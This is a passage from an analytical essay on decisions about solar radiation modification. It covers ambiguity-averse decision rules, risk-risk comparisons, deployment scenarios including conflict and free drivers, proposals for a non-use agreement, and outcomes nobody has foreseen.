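Recursive models restore consistency by working backwards. At each date, the planner adds the value of the present period to a cautious valuation of what comes next:

value now = utility now + β × (cautious value of the next period)

Here β is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later periods. Because the planner uses the same valuation at every date, she has no reason to abandon her plan when news arrives.

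With maxmin, this requires enlarging the set of probability models to include every combination of one model's chance of receiving some news with another model's probabilities after that news. In the urn, one model gives a one-third chance of hearing "not yellow", and another gives a one-third chance of black after "not yellow". Combining them puts the probability of black at 1/9, although the gambler knows it is 1/3.

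With the larger set, the gambler prefers black from the start and never switches. She is consistent, but only because she treats a known probability as unknown. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider a method inadequate if it works only for certain kinds of news, since people cannot choose what they will learn. A government that expects only partial answers from SRM research would often face this problem.

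*Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) proves that if a planner has recursive preferences and prefers any plan that gives higher discounted utility in every state, her ambiguity aversion cannot change with her level of welfare. For example, climate damage that makes the world poorer cannot make her more averse to ambiguity.

The squared-loss rule in the earlier examples does not meet this condition, because its ambiguity aversion equals one divided by the loss. An exponential rule does meet it. Such a planner chooses the option with the lowest average of

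e^(α × loss)

where α measures her aversion to ambiguity. With all four models equally weighted, she accepts SRM at α = 0.5 and rejects it at α = 0.6. The earlier result therefore survives: moderate aversion can favour SRM while strong aversion opposes it.

Experiments cannot settle whether people *should* dislike ambiguity, but they show how much attitudes differ. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets, two of which had unknown odds. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average. A model of ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43% of participants, while a model that assumed a single probability distribution better explained those of 45%. A government that wanted to follow its citizens' attitudes to ambiguity would have to combine very different ones.

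### What the comparison leaves out

Legal Planet also criticizes "risk-risk" comparisons, which weigh the dangers of SRM against those of climate change, for offering a false choice. Some versions imply that without SRM there would be no further emission cuts or adaptation. They also assume that countries would use SRM to reduce climate damage, though a government might instead want it for security or to keep selling fossil fuels.

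Whether SRM appears worthwhile can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose the climate loss is 10 if emission cuts fail and 2 if they succeed, and that SRM halves this loss but adds a loss of 3 from side effects. If *p* is the chance that the cuts fail, the expected loss is 2 + 8*p* without SRM and 4 + 4*p* with it. Comparing SRM only with unchecked warming means setting *p* at 1, in which case SRM lowers the loss from 10 to 8. But SRM raises the expected loss whenever *p* is below one half.

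SRM could also change *p*. If its availability made the cuts 10 percentage points more likely to fail, SRM would be justified only if *p* were above 0.6. If it also created a 10% chance of a conflict with a loss of 20, SRM would never be the better choice in this example. These numbers are invented, and a fair comparison would also include conflicts caused by warming.

In *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) object that climate simulations usually assume cooperation and uninterrupted injections. They warn that relying on such best cases could distort the evidence used to make decisions that may be irreversible.

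| Type | How SRM operates | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Idealized | Reliable, cooperative and temporary | Low by assumption |
| Imperfect cooperation | Global, with technical faults and disagreements | Moderate risks of several kinds |
| Conflict | Rival blocs act separately | Interruptions and coercion |
| Free driver | A coalition serves its own interests | Large losses for other regions |
| Moral hazard | Reliable and global | SRM replaces emission cuts |

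The G6-1.5K-SAI simulations belong to the first type. This makes them poor evidence about how a real programme would turn out, though it does not make their estimates of cooling or ozone loss wrong.

Sanderson and colleagues also argue that the speed at which SRM acts creates a political danger. Emission cuts affect temperature so slowly that a year of bad weather or a change of government has little effect on the climate. With SRM, a drought could lead a government to stop the injections, even if the drought happened by chance, and temperatures would then rebound.

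This criticism applies less to the economic studies that include a sudden stop. But those studies usually fix the chance of a stop in advance, so it does not change with bad weather or disputes between countries. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon says the idea that simple policies could prevent a termination shock relies on "heroically optimistic" assumptions about global cooperation. She would start planning from the worst cases instead.

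Sanderson and colleagues do not estimate how likely each type of deployment is, and they acknowledge that the right decision rule for such risks "remains undefined". They mention minimax regret as one candidate. This rule could account for conflict, but only if someone first estimated the losses conflict would cause.

### SRM as an instrument of power

Most economic models of rival countries assume each has a preferred temperature. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, argue that a government might use SRM to gain influence instead. Many researchers say SRM would make a poor weapon because nobody could aim it precisely and it might harm its user. Möller and Young answer that nuclear weapons share these drawbacks, yet states still threaten to use them. A country running SRM could also threaten to stop it.

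Möller and Young cite interviews in which national security professionals compared SRM with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The interviews show that governments might see SRM as a threat, but not that hostile use is likely. Being seen as a threat could make SRM dangerous even if it worked badly as a weapon. Möller and Young also say that SRM is as likely to serve other strategic interests as climate policy, but they give no estimate to support this.

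They want climate scientists and political scientists to study worst cases together, so that governments can prepare safeguards such as a hotline between rival leaders. They acknowledge that this research could also help a hostile government design its programme.

### The case for a non-use agreement

Some opponents want governments to renounce SRM altogether. Biermann and others (2022), whom Davies and Vinders cite, propose an international non-use agreement under which governments would rule out deployment, outdoor experiments and public funding for developing the technology. They argue that the present international system could not govern SRM fairly, so better estimates of the side effects would not remove their main objection.

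Möller and Young recount a somewhat encouraging history. In 1974 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against hostile changes to the environment, and its first draft would effectively have banned SRM. The United States insisted on weaker wording, so the final treaty is not generally seen as a legal obstacle to SRM, but it helped create a decades-long taboo against research on climate intervention.

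Opponents of a ban reply that it could leave the world unprepared. Segall and Worthington (2026), whom Möller and Young cite, call banning research a "catastrophic mistake". Zeckhauser and Wagner compare refusing to study SRM to refusing a promising treatment for chronic kidney disease because it might have undiscovered side effects.

Davies and Vinders object mainly to permanent decisions about SRM. Under EU law, governments must review precautionary decisions as evidence and circumstances change, so they consider it irrational and unlawful either to ban SRM permanently or to commit irrevocably to developing it. A temporary moratorium avoids this problem but sends a weaker signal that emission cuts are the only way forward.

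A non-use agreement would also have to deal with the free driver, the country most eager for cooling. If that country stayed outside, the agreement would restrain only countries less likely to deploy. It could still help by making deployment politically damaging for outsiders. But a strict ban on research would leave members less able to detect an outsider's programme or judge its effects.

### Outcomes nobody has imagined

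Expected utility, the smooth ambiguity model, maxmin and minimax regret all require a list of possible outcomes, so none of them can account for an outcome that nobody has imagined.

In robust control, the imagined opponent can increase the damage from side effects without anyone having to name the cause, so the method offers a little more protection against an unknown cause of a known kind of harm. But the opponent cannot introduce a completely new kind of harm, because relative entropy, the usual measure of distance between models, becomes infinite if a distorted model gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the benchmark.

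A planner could add an entry for "something else", but she would have to invent its probability and its losses. Suppose she gives it a 10% weight in the four-model example and a loss of 10 without SRM. Under the squared-loss rule, she accepts SRM if the unforeseen outcome's loss with SRM is 11, but rejects it if that loss is 12. She has no evidence for choosing between 11 and 12.

Zeckhauser and Wagner find it hard to imagine pleasant surprises from climate change, so they expect its true cost to be higher than current estimates. SRM could also bring unpleasant surprises, and nobody can count the unknown outcomes to see whether SRM or climate change has more. EU law gives no weight to purely hypothetical dangers, so an unimagined outcome cannot count for or against SRM until someone finds evidence for it.
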